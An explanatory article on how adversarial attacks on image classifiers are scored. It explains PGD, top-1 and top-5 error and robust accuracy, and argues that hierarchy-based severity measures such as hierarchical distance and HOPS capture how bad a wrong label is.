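# Severity of adversarial misclassification in image classifiers

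## How image classifiers are attacked and scored

An image classifier is a computer program, now usually a neural network, that gives a picture one label from a fixed list. An adversarial attack deliberately makes a small change to the picture so that the classifier's output changes, although a person would still give the picture its original label. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in 2013, and researchers have since studied attacks and defences extensively, mostly by counting how often attacks succeed. The severity of adversarial misclassification instead concerns what the classifier outputs after an attack and how much harm that output could do. An attack can change the label from one dog breed to another or from a dog to a fire engine, or it may only reorder the labels ranked below the top one.

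### From an image to a ranked list

A classifier receives a colour image as a list of numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. An image 32 pixels wide and 32 high therefore has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The network condenses these numbers into a shorter list of features, and its last layer combines the features into one score per label. These scores, called logits, can be any number, positive or negative.

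A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of label $i$ and there are $C$ labels, the probability of label $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a toy classifier has only three labels and, for a photograph of a husky, produces logits of 5 for husky, 4 for malamute (a similar sled dog) and 0 for fire engine. The exponentials are about 148.4, 54.6 and 1, so the probabilities are roughly 73%, 27% and 0.5%. A larger logit always gives a larger exponential, so softmax never changes the order of the labels, and ranking them by logit or by probability gives the same list. The first label on that list is the classifier's prediction.

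Training a classifier requires a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. Both training and attacks usually use the cross-entropy loss, $L(x, y) = -\log p_y$, where $x$ is the image and $y$ its correct label. For the husky photograph it is about 0.32. The formula uses only the correct label's probability, so swapping malamute's 27% with fire engine's 0.5% would not change the loss. *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) points out that this standard training set-up ignores all relationships between classes.

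### Adversarial examples and the attacker's budget

An adversarial example is an image $x'$, made by slightly altering an original $x$, that the classifier $f$ gets wrong. Theorists have defined this error in three ways, which Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) set out in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. In the first, the prediction only has to change, $f(x') \neq f(x)$. In the second, it must be wrong for the altered image, $f(x') \neq c(x')$, where $c$ is the label a person would give. In the third, it must differ from the true label of the original, $f(x') \neq c(x)$. These definitions nearly coincide for an accurate classifier and a small alteration, because $f(x)$ is usually right and the alteration doesn't change what the picture shows. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Virmaux and colleagues,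 2021) also requires the classifier to have labelled the original correctly. Without this condition, an error the classifier already made would count as a successful attack.

The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, is the largest alteration the attacker may make, as measured by a norm on the pixel values. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line length of all the changes taken together. The usual $\ell_\infty$ budget for the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset is 8/255, which lets every colour value move by up to 8 steps on its scale from 0 to 255. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of robustness testing, traces that convention to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. A budget can also be too large to be meaningful. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker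 who may move every value by more than half its range can turn any photograph into a uniform grey rectangle, which no classifier could label.

Attacks can also be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns any wrong label, so that $f(x') \neq y$. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label $y^*$ in advance and succeeds only if $f(x') = y^*$. Targeted attacks are harder, though perhaps not by much. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the $\ell_2$ perturbation each kind of attack needed on the same images at several resolutions. Targeted attacks needed only modestly larger perturbations, and the gap narrowed as resolution rose.

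Attackers also differ in what they know about the classifier. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, distinguish white-box attackers, who can use the network's internal parameters, from black-box attackers, who cannot. A black-box attacker may query the classifier and use its outputs, or may build adversarial examples on a substitute network and hope they transfer to the real one.

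### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It searches within the budget for an image with a high loss, meaning one where the network assigns the correct label a low probability. An untargeted $\ell_\infty$ attack runs as follows.

1. Start from the original image plus random noise, with each value shifted by a random amount between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.
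2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This gives, for every pixel value, the direction and rate at which the loss changes when that value rises.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project back into the budget: reset any value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original to the nearest permitted value, and keep all values within the range of a valid image.
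5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

In one line, with $\Pi$ for the projection and $x_t$ for the image after $t$ steps,

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\right)\right)$$

Take a single red value of 100, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2. It may end anywhere from 92 to 108. If the noise starts it at 103 and the gradient stays positive, it goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. The same thing happens to all the other values at once. The sign in step 3 makes sense because the $\ell_\infty$ budget limits each value separately: if the loss were a straight-line function of the image, the best move would be to push every value as far as allowed in its own harmful direction. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, does exactly that in a single step of size $\epsilon$. (The procedure climbs the loss, so "descent"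 looks like a misnomer. It is descent on the negative of the loss.)

In the targeted version, the attacker replaces the correct label in the loss with the chosen label $y^*$ and changes the plus sign to a minus. Each step then lowers the loss for $y^*$, which raises that label's probability. The untargeted version lowers the correct label's probability without specifying which other labels should gain it.

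PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst image in the budget, because the loss has many separate peaks. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks were far apart but nearly equal in height, and the researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Evaluators have since become more cautious and run several attacks together, usually as AutoAttack, which combines two PGD variants with two other methods. According to *Auto-ART*, AutoAttack's developers re-tested more than 50 defended models and often found the robustness overstated by more than ten percentage points. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench, the field's reference leaderboard. RobustBench's headline ranking is for CIFAR-10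 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and an untargeted attack.

### Four ways to keep score

Let there be $N$ test images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, and let $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Top-1 error is the share of images whose highest-scoring label is wrong:

$$\text{top-1 error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) \neq y_i]$$

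Top-k error is more lenient. With $T_k(x_i)$ for the $k$ highest-scoring labels,

$$\text{top-}k\text{ error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[y_i \notin T_k(x_i)]$$

The best-known version, top-5, was used because the contest's annotators marked only one object per picture, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). A photograph labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and allowing five guesses kept a classifier from losing a point for naming the apple first.

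Robust accuracy brings in the attacker. It is the share of images that keep their correct label under every perturbation $\delta$ within the budget:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i + \delta) = y_i]$$

Nobody can compute a realistic network's accuracy under the strongest possible attack exactly. *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of black-box attacks, notes that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which in practice rules out an efficient exact method. Evaluators therefore run a particular attack and report the network's accuracy under it. This is an upper bound, since a stronger attack might have caused more errors. The bound can be loose, as it was for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0%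 under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps, all with the same budget.

Attack success rate looks at the contest from the attacker's side. Dong and colleagues define it for an untargeted attack $A$ as

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } f(A(x_i)) \neq y_i]$$

where $M$ is the number of images the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. For a targeted attack they count the images with $f(A(x_i)) = y_i^*$ and divide by all $N$. The denominators matter when comparing papers. If none of the images that Mądry and colleagues' network already got wrong turned right by accident, the twenty-step attack had a success rate of (87.3 − 45.8) / 87.3, or about 48%, while top-1 error under attack was 54.2%. Only for a classifier with no errors on clean images do the two figures agree.

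Dong and colleagues also found that which of two defences is more robust can change with the budget or the number of attack steps, and they recommend plotting whole curves. But each of the four scores records only a yes or a no for each image, so every point on such a curve is still an average of ones and zeros. An attack that makes the classifier call the husky photograph a malamute adds 1 to the top-1 error, as does one that makes it call the photograph a fire engine. Targeted scores have the same limitation in Dong and colleagues' benchmark, which drew each target at random from all the wrong labels and counted every hit equally. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), a typical recent defence paper, still reports accuracy on clean images and then accuracy under one attack after another, including AutoAttack.

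### The datasets and their class hierarchies

Mistaking a husky for a fire engine is a more severe error than mistaking it for a malamute, but measuring the difference requires a record of which labels are related. The most common record is a class hierarchy, a tree that groups specific labels under broader ones. The classifier chooses among the most specific labels, called leaves, and a broader label that contains several leaves is called a superclass. The height of the lowest superclass that contains two labels is a simple measure of how far apart they are. For husky and malamute, that superclass is dog, which is low in the tree, while for husky and fire engine it is near the top.

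Four datasets supply most of the evidence on severity.

| Dataset | Labels | Images | Class hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (challenge version) | 1,000 | about 1.43 million | WordNet, a database of English words |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 60,000 | vehicles and animals |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 60,000 | 20 superclasses of five labels each |
| iNaturalist-H | 1,010 | 268,243 | biological tree with eight levels |

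ImageNet takes its class hierarchy from WordNet. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) gives the example that birds are vertebrates and vertebrates are organisms. The organisers of the ImageNet challenge chose its 1,000 labels so that none is an ancestor of another, so "dog" and "husky" cannot both be labels. In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to make the task more fine-grained, bringing the total to 120 breeds. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) counts 130 labels under canines. A wrong label chosen at random for a husky would therefore be another canine about 13% of the time.

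The CIFAR datasets are smaller and their groupings cruder. Alex Krizhevsky, one of their creators, lists no superclasses for CIFAR-10, but its ten labels divide easily into four vehicles and six animals, and Ma and colleagues use a two-way split of this kind. CIFAR-100 has official superclasses, but some are odd. Mushrooms are grouped with fruit and vegetables, although Krizhevsky concedes that they are not really either. Bus and streetcar are in different superclasses, "vehicles 1" and "vehicles 2", while bicycle and train share one. Errors that cross a superclass boundary in CIFAR-100 are often bad, but the boundary is only a rough guide to severity.

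iNaturalist-H has a firmer basis, since its tree is a biological taxonomy. The images come from a 2019 contest whose organisers, on the page *inaturalist 2019* (2019), describe its species as highly similar. Bertinetto and colleagues divided the images anew into training, validation and test sets, because the contest's test labels were not public. Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021), in *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*, later used that version to study attacks. Every label in it is a living thing, so no error there can turn an animal into a vehicle.

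The scores above don't use these trees, although they were already available. Ma and colleagues point out that a car's vision system may cause a death if it mistakes a pedestrian for a car, but will probably do little harm if it mistakes a car for a bus. Similarly, Ozbulak and colleagues ask whether mistaking one brown dog breed for another should carry the same weight as misreading a road sign and causing a crash. Robust accuracy gives both errors the same weight.

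## The kinds of adversarial outcome and what top-1 error does with them

An attack can change the ranked list of labels for the husky photograph in several ways. The mildest is a ranking change, in which husky stays on top and only the order beneath it changes. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) gives a simple case in which the budget lets the attacker move each logit enough for the third label to overtake the second, but not enough for the second to catch the first. The attacker can then change which two labels are at the top of the list, but not the prediction.

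If the top label does change, there are three main possibilities:

- The new label was already among the five highest for the unaltered image, its clean top five. Malamute replacing husky is a typical swap of this sort.
- The new label comes from outside the clean top five but is similar to the correct one, which makes the error a near confusion. The classifier might call the husky a Samoyed, another thick-coated northern dog.
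- The new label is unrelated to the correct one, as when the husky becomes a fire engine. This is a distant error.

These categories overlap a little, since malamute is both similar to husky and highly ranked. Swaps within the top five have their own entry because the classifier rated the new label fairly likely before the attack. Ozbulak and colleagues call such errors plausible misclassifications and doubt that all of them should count as successful attacks.

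The line between near and distant errors can be drawn formally. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2022), in *Superclass Adversarial Attack*, write $S(y)$ for the set of labels in the same superclass as the correct label $y$. An altered image $x^*$ within the budget is a superclass adversarial example if

$$f(x^*) \notin S(y)$$

If each superclass contains only one label, then $S(y) = \{y\}$ and the condition becomes the ordinary $f(x^*) \neq y$. Top-1 error is therefore the special case of this scheme in which no two labels are related.

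### Rank, meaning and confidence

A label's rank in the clean prediction depends on the classifier and the photograph, while its similarity in meaning to the correct label depends on neither. The two often agree, because similar things tend to look alike and a classifier tends to give them similar scores. But they can differ, so Ozbulak and colleagues had to sort their adversarial examples twice, once by clean rank and once by shared group in the ImageNet hierarchy.

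A classifier's ranking of labels can differ from how close those labels are in meaning to the true class. Huskies and sleds appear in the same photographs, so a classifier may well rank sled fifth for a picture of a husky, although one is an animal and the other a vehicle. Samoyed is close in meaning to husky but can rank far down the list for a husky with dark markings.

The label an attack produces may name something that is in the picture. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues had people re-annotate 10,000 ImageNet photographs and found that 2,156 contained objects from at least two of the dataset's classes. In 650 of those, most annotators picked something other than the official label as the main object. If an attack changes the top label from "husky" to "sled" for a photograph of a husky pulling a sled, the new label is true of something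 in the photograph, but it still counts as a top-1 error and as a distant error in the hierarchy.

*Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) measures how well similarity in meaning matches a classifier's own ranking of which classes are alike. The study takes the labels that an outside source rates most and least similar to the correct one, and checks where they fall in the classifier's ranking. The outside sources included WordNet and CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. CLIP was consistently better than WordNet at finding labels that the classifier also ranked as dissimilar, while the two did about equally well at finding similar ones. Which label counts as furthest from "husky" therefore depends on the source of the similarity ratings.

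Adversarial outcomes differ, third, in the classifier's confidence. A classifier might call the husky a fire engine with a probability of 35% or 99%, and a system that sends doubtful images to a person would probably catch only the first. An attack can also lower confidence without changing the order of the labels, for instance by cutting the probability of husky from 62% to 40%, which affects neither top-1 nor top-5 error.

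### One husky, four attacks

The numbers in this example are invented. A classifier with 1,000 labels is run on a clean photograph of a husky and on four attacked versions of it, one for each outcome. The table gives the five most probable labels for each image, and the remaining probability is spread over the other labels.

| Image | Five highest labels | Top-1 verdict | Top-5 verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
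| Clean | husky 62%, malamute 20%, Eskimo dog 9%, wolf 4%, sled 2% | correct | correct |
| Ranking change | husky 48%, sled 22%, malamute 14%, Eskimo dog 8%, wolf 3% | correct | correct |
| Swap within the clean top five | malamute 51%, husky 30%, Eskimo dog 10%, wolf 4%, sled 1% | error | correct |
| Near confusion from outside the top five | Samoyed 46%, malamute 18%, Eskimo dog 13%, wolf 8%, elkhound 6% | error | error |
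| Distant error | fire engine 55%, husky 25%, malamute 9%, Eskimo dog 4%, wolf 2% | error | correct |

Top-1 error counts malamute, Samoyed and fire engine as equally wrong, and it doesn't register sled's rise from fifth place to second. Top-5 error counts only the image labelled Samoyed as wrong, because husky has slipped to sixth place there, with 5%, even though Samoyed is a mild mistake. It counts the image labelled malamute as correct, but also the one labelled fire engine, which is the worst mistake, because husky is still second on that list.

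This happens because top-5 error depends only on whether the correct label is among the top five, not on which label ranked first. This leniency suits photographs with several objects, but Tsipras and colleagues found that it inflates accuracy on photographs of a single object by counting several wrong predictions as valid. The problem is worse if a program acts on the first label alone, because it will treat the image as a fire engine even though husky ranked second.

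Cross-entropy loss ranks the errors in much the same odd order. The Samoyed list, where husky has a probability of 5%, has a loss of about 3.0, compared with 1.4 for the fire engine list and 1.2 for the malamute list. The Samoyed image would therefore be the best result for an untargeted attack that maximizes this loss.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose two more invented classifiers face the same attack on the same 100 images.

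| | Still correct | Near confusions | Distant errors | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 55 | 5 | 40% |
| Model B | 40 | 10 | 50 | 40% |

The two models would tie on a leaderboard, although Model B makes ten times as many distant errors. Which model is safer depends on the task, but for most tasks where the grouping is meaningful, it would be strange to have no preference. Jeanneret and colleagues call the dimension that top-1 error omits "adversarial severity" and illustrate it with video surveillance. An attack that makes the system report "running" when someone is playing does little harm, but the consequences may be serious if that person is robbing a shop.

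If a third model kept the right label on only 30 images, with 68 near confusions and 2 distant errors, it would rank below both A and B on the leaderboard. An operator worried only about distant errors might still prefer it to both.

In real classifiers, the number of mistakes can change without much change in their severity, at least when there is no attacker. Bertinetto and colleagues compared well-known ImageNet networks from successive years and found that top-1 error had fallen sharply, while the severity of the remaining mistakes had hardly changed.

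Models A and B have equal numbers of errors because adding mild errors makes a model's mistakes look less severe on average. Suppose Model B made near confusions on the 40 images it now gets right. Distant errors would fall from 83% of its mistakes to 50%, although their number would not change. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) found that several methods that seemed to make a classifier's mistakes less severe had largely added mild mistakes to the severe ones.

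Top-1 error also doesn't measure how hard the attacker had to work. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a robust accuracy of 90% gives no information about the images that are easiest to attack. That paper uses "severity" in a different sense, calling a failure more severe if a smaller perturbation is enough to cause it. By that definition, misclassifying a husky as a malamute under a budget of 1/255 is more severe than misclassifying it as a fire engine under a budget of 8/255.

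### Sorting by what the attacker wants

Security researchers had a way of sorting attacks well before they took up severity, and it starts from the attacker's aim. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, list four goals:

1. Confidence reduction: make the classifier less sure of its label.
2. Misclassification: change the label to any other label.
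3. Targeted misclassification: produce an input that gets a chosen label. The input need not start as a picture of anything, and can be a set of speckles that the classifier reads as a digit.
4. Source/target misclassification: take a particular picture and make the classifier give it a chosen label, such as turning an image of one digit into another digit in the classifier's eyes.

The terminology has since changed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) uses "targeted attack" as another name for the fourth goal, as does most work on image classifiers.

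This list sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, whereas near confusion and distant error describe results, and the goal alone does not determine how severe the error is. An attacker with the second goal succeeds whether the classifier outputs "malamute", "Samoyed" or "fire engine". An attacker who achieves the fourth goal causes a near confusion if the chosen label is "malamute" and a distant error if it is "fire engine". If the attacker aims for "fire engine" and gets "malamute", the attack has failed at the fourth goal, but the classifier is still wrong. Confidence reduction may or may not change the ranking of the labels.

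Papernot and colleagues had little reason to ask about severity. They tested their attack on handwritten digits, where it reached its chosen label 97% of the time while altering about 4% of the pixels on average. Digits have no breeds or species, and reading a 3 as a 7 is not obviously worse than reading it as an 8. (On a cheque it might be, but that depends on where the digit stands.)

The official classification still sorts attacks by the attacker's intention. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on predictive AI by the stage of learning at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It divides evasion attacks, which alter an image after the model has been trained, into targeted and untargeted ones. The scheme does not classify attacks by how wrong the resulting label is.

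Some goals do include a judgement about harm. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where a defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless, not harmless ones that raise an alarm. Only the first mistake lets malware in, but similarity in meaning cannot capture this difference because the distance between "malicious" and "harmless" is the same in both directions.

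### The case for keeping top-1 error

With so much missing from it, top-1 error might seem due for replacement. There are good reasons why researchers have kept it.

Top-1 error can be computed without deciding which labels are similar. Anyone who wants to discount confusions between similar labels has to make that decision, and may make it badly. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025), which studies attacks that place misleading words in an image, counts every misclassification as a success because any of them might do harm in critical settings. Its example is one road sign read as another. The two signs would share a superclass in most hierarchies, so a measure based on meaning would rate the error as mild even though it could endanger a driver. Kumano and colleagues note that their method works with any grouping, including one based on danger. Grouping by danger would handle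 the road signs, but someone would have to define the groups for each use, and two laboratories with different groups would get different scores for the same classifier.

The second reason is comparison across papers. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) have run the same standard attack on more than 120 models for the *RobustBench* leaderboard. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the leaderboard also records each model's architecture, its place and year of publication, and whether it used extra training data. A reader can easily compare a model from 2019 with one from 2024. But the leaderboard does not record the wrong labels, so a reader could not use it to tell Model A from Model B.

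Outside such a leaderboard, results that use the same measure are less comparable than they seem, because they also depend on the choice of source images. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) started with 19,025 ImageNet photographs that seven networks all labelled correctly. The rate at which attacks transferred from one network to another could differ by up to 12.5% depending on which 1,000 photographs were drawn. Ordinary noise or a change of contrast was enough to change the label of about half the photographs on at least one network, and top-1 error gives these fragile images the same weight as the rest.

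Security researchers probably favour top-1 error mainly because it gives defenders no room to explain away a failure. Carlini and colleagues report that most proposed defences fail soon after publication, and they insist that a defence must come with a claim that some experiment could contradict. One altered image is enough to refute the claim that no perturbation within a given budget changes the label. A claim that no perturbation causes a serious error is only as testable as its definition of "serious", which a defender whose classifier has just failed would be tempted to adjust.

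If no perturbation within the budget can change an image's top label, then none can cause a distant error, so the image needs no separate check on severity, though an attack may still change the ranking of its other labels. Severity matters for the remaining images, which are 60 out of 100 for Models A and B. Even for those, the split between near and distant errors describes the results of only one attack. A different attack might have turned many of Model A's 55 near confusions into distant errors, which is a reason to be cautious about crediting a model for mild errors.

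Some evidence also suggests that top-1 error was once enough. In the early years of the ImageNet contest, Russakovsky and colleagues scored entries by top-1 error, top-5 error and a hierarchical error that penalised confusing a dog with a container ship more than confusing it with another breed. The entries ranked in the same order on all three, and from 2012 the organisers used only top-5. But the hierarchical error was averaged over all images, with correct answers counted as zero, so an entry with fewer mistakes would usually score better however severe those mistakes were. Bertinetto and colleagues looked only at the mistakes, which allowed them to find that severity had not changed while every contest score improved. The contest also had no attacker choosing which wrong label an entry would give.

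## Measuring how bad a wrong label is

To compare the severity of two mistakes, a researcher needs a number for each pair of labels, such as husky and malamute or husky and fire engine. The ImageNet contest derived these numbers from a class hierarchy, and most later work has done the same. Other researchers have used language models or estimates of harm, or compared texts when the model answers in sentences. These methods can give very different numbers for the same mistake. Even when the numbers are sensible, averaging them carelessly can make a worse classifier look better.

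### Height in the class hierarchy

In the contest's hierarchical error, Russakovsky and colleagues charged each wrong label the height of the lowest group that contains both it and the correct label. A group's height is the number of steps from it down to its furthest leaf. With $y$ for the correct label, $\hat{y}$ for the predicted one and LCA for "lowest common ancestor", the hierarchical distance is

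$$d(y, \hat{y}) = \text{height}\left(\text{LCA}(y, \hat{y})\right)$$

The measure then fell out of use. Bertinetto and colleagues, who revived it, attribute this partly to the example set by Alex Krizhevsky and his colleagues, who reported their well-known ImageNet results only in top-k error. Later deep-learning work did the same.

A small invented tree shows how the distance works. Its root, "thing", splits into "animal" and "vehicle". Animal contains the groups dog (husky and malamute) and cat (tabby and Siamese), plus goldfish and tench, which sit directly under animal because the tree has no fish group. Vehicle contains the group truck (fire engine and tow truck). Dog has a height of 1, animal 2 and thing 3, so a husky is at distance 1 from a malamute, 2 from a tabby and 3 from a fire engine.

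The steps differ in size. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* points out that if every group splits in two, each extra unit of distance doubles the number of labels in the shared group.

In addition to height, *Hierarchical Prompt Learning for Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports path length, which is the number of branches between the two labels, and the overlap between their sets of ancestors. The overlap is the number of groups in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The table shows all three measures for the invented tree, counting each label as a member of its own set of ancestors.

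| Correct and predicted label | Height | Path length | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky, malamute | 1 | 2 | 0.60 |
| Husky, tabby | 2 | 4 | 0.33 |
| Husky, fire engine | 3 | 6 | 0.14 |
| Goldfish, tench | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |

The measures rank the three husky mistakes in the same order but differ on how far apart the two fish are. Height puts goldfish and tench as far apart as a dog and a cat, because the height of "animal" depends on its deepest branch, and neither fish is on that branch. Path length puts them as close together as husky and malamute. *Evaluation Measures for Hierarchical Classification* (2013) found that scores built on all of a label's ancestors, such as overlap, penalize mistakes too heavily where labels have many ancestors, and proposed versions based on the lowest common ancestor instead.

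### The averaging trap

Bertinetto and colleagues' average over wrongly labelled images only is the average mistake, and the contest's average over every image is the mean distance. If $M$ of $N$ images are wrong, the two figures are

$$\text{average mistake} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i:\,\hat{y}_i \neq y_i} d(y_i, \hat{y}_i), \qquad \text{mean distance} = \frac{M}{N} \times \text{average mistake}$$

Suppose a classifier gets 10 of 100 images wrong, each at distance 4. Its average mistake is 4, and its mean distance over all 100 images is 0.40. A second classifier makes the same 10 errors and 30 more at distance 1. Its average mistake is (40 + 30) / 40 = 1.75, which looks like a large improvement even though it makes four times as many errors. Its mean distance is higher, at 0.70.

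*No Cost Likelihood Manipulation* explains that extra mistakes lower the average severity of mistakes whenever they are milder, on average, than the existing ones. *Hier-COS* (Sani and Anand, 2025) lists a similar case on iNaturalist-H. A network trained with ordinary cross-entropy labels 70.9% of images correctly, and its mistakes have an average severity of 2.23. Another network, trained to give partial credit to related species, labels only 22.7% correctly, yet its mistakes have a lower average severity of 2.06. When the average includes all images, with correct labels counted as zero, the second network scores worse, at 1.60 against 0.65.

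Even a small difference in the average severity of mistakes can mislead a reader. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (Liang and Davis, 2025) compares ways of describing labels to CLIP. On photographs of food, one method's mistakes were slightly less severe on average than those made with the standard descriptions (2.42 against 2.45), but it made more of them, so its mean distance over all images was higher (0.17 against 0.15).

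Attacks make the problem worse because they raise error rates by very different amounts. If a stronger attack causes all the distant errors of a weaker one and adds many near confusions, the average severity of its mistakes is lower. A table that reported only this average would make the stronger attack look less severe.

*No Cost Likelihood Manipulation* therefore goes back to the mean over all images. That removes the problem, but Sani and Anand object that the mean mostly follows accuracy and doesn't adequately capture severity. The mean also fixes how many mild errors count as much as one severe error. Ten errors at distance 4 and forty at distance 1 both give 0.40 over 100 images, though an operator who cares about fire engines but not malamutes would hardly consider them equally bad.

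The safest report gives the number of mistakes at each distance alongside the top-1 error. Liang and Davis plotted these counts for ImageNet, using a tree of height 13. Vision transformers (a common type of image network) trained only on ImageNet tended to make more mistakes at distance 7 or above than CLIP did, a difference that an average would have made harder to see.

### Trees of different shapes

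The severity of an average mistake of 2 depends on the height of the dataset's label tree. In Sani and Anand's experiments, ordinary cross-entropy training gave an average mistake of 2.09 on a dataset of aircraft models, 2.33 on CIFAR-100 and 2.23 on iNaturalist-H. The three trees have heights of 3, 5 and 7, so the average mistake covers about 70% of the greatest possible distance for aircraft, 47% for CIFAR-100 and 32% for iNaturalist-H.

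Dividing by the height of the tree puts the figures on one scale but doesn't correct for uneven branches. For 13 of the 100 aircraft labels, the nearest other label is at distance 3, so every mistake on those aircraft gets the maximum score, however alike the two planes look. The labels in some datasets don't form a tree. Liang and Davis had to drop 73 of 397 scene labels because each had more than one parent in the hierarchy.

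A tidy tree can also be a poor guide to appearance. Biological trees record descent, so they place a dolphin closer to a husky, another mammal, than to a shark. A classifier that mistakes a dolphin for a shark has made an understandable visual error, but the two labels are far apart in the tree.

Scoring by broad groups has the same problem. Wen, Lekkala and colleagues (2022), in *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?*, trained a network to sort photographs into ten superclasses taken from WordNet. It classified 17.71% of truck photographs as cars and 0.29% as birds. A score based only on whether the predicted superclass is correct would count both mistakes as equally bad.

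### Two proposed replacements

Sani and Anand identify a flaw in a common measure of ranked lists, which averages the hierarchical distance of the first $k$ labels and so ignores their order. For CIFAR-100, they compared the best possible list of 20 labels with the same list reversed, which puts the correct label last. Both lists score 2.06, although the first has a top-1 accuracy of 100% and the second has 0%.

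Their alternative, the Hierarchically Ordered Preference Score (HOPS), compares the classifier's list with the order the tree recommends:

$$\text{HOPS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \eta_j\, |z_j - \hat{z}_j|}{\sum_j \eta_j\, |z_j - z^*_j|}$$

Here $z_j$ is the rank that belongs in position $j$, $\hat{z}_j$ is the recommended rank of the label the classifier put there, and $z^*_j$ is the recommended rank of the label in that position under the worst possible order. The weights $\eta_j$ decrease down the list. The score is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for the worst.

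Take just four labels, with husky correct and the recommended order husky, malamute, tabby, fire engine. The ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4, and the worst order reverses them, for a total difference of 3 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 8. With equal weights for simplicity:

- Malamute, husky, tabby, fire engine has a difference of 2 and scores 0.75.
- Husky, fire engine, malamute, tabby has a difference of 4 and scores 0.50.
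- Fire engine, husky, malamute, tabby has a difference of 6 and scores 0.25.

The distant error scores worst, as it should. But the second list, which has the right label on top and changes only the ranking below it, scores worse than a near confusion with the wrong label on top. Weights that fall steeply enough would reverse this, so the choice of weights determines how much a ranking change matters compared with a near confusion.

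HOPS can distinguish classifiers that older measures score almost the same. On CIFAR-100, the cross-entropy network and Sani and Anand's own method both had an accuracy of about 77.8%, and the average severity of their mistakes was 2.33 and 2.21. Their HOPS scores were 0.54 and 0.93. Most of that gap must come from the labels ranked below the first, so it matters much more for a system that shows users several suggestions than for one that acts on the top label. HOPS also combines accuracy, severity and order into one number, so a reader can't recover the count of distant errors from it.

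Lanus, Wolodkin and Freeman (2025), in *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation*, keep to the predicted label and let the tester put weights on the branches of the tree. The weights on every path from root to leaf must add up to 1. One of their scores rewards the weight $s$ that the two labels' paths share, subtracts the weight $u$ on the branches between the labels, and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1:

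$$\text{score} = \frac{s - u + 2}{3}$$

This score doesn't suit classifiers that can answer with a broad label such as "dog", because a correct broad answer scores below the maximum. Lanus and colleagues added two variants that adjust for this. An ordinary image classifier can only output leaves, so it doesn't have this problem, and the formula is simpler. Each leaf's path has a total weight of 1, so $u = 2(1 - s)$ and the score equals $s$, the weight from the root down to the lowest common ancestor.

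The score then depends heavily on the branch weights. In the invented tree, suppose the branches from root to husky have weights of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. Labeling the husky a tabby scores 0.90, close to the maximum of 1. With weights of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, the same mistake scores 0.10. Labeling the husky a fire engine scores 0 under both sets of weights.

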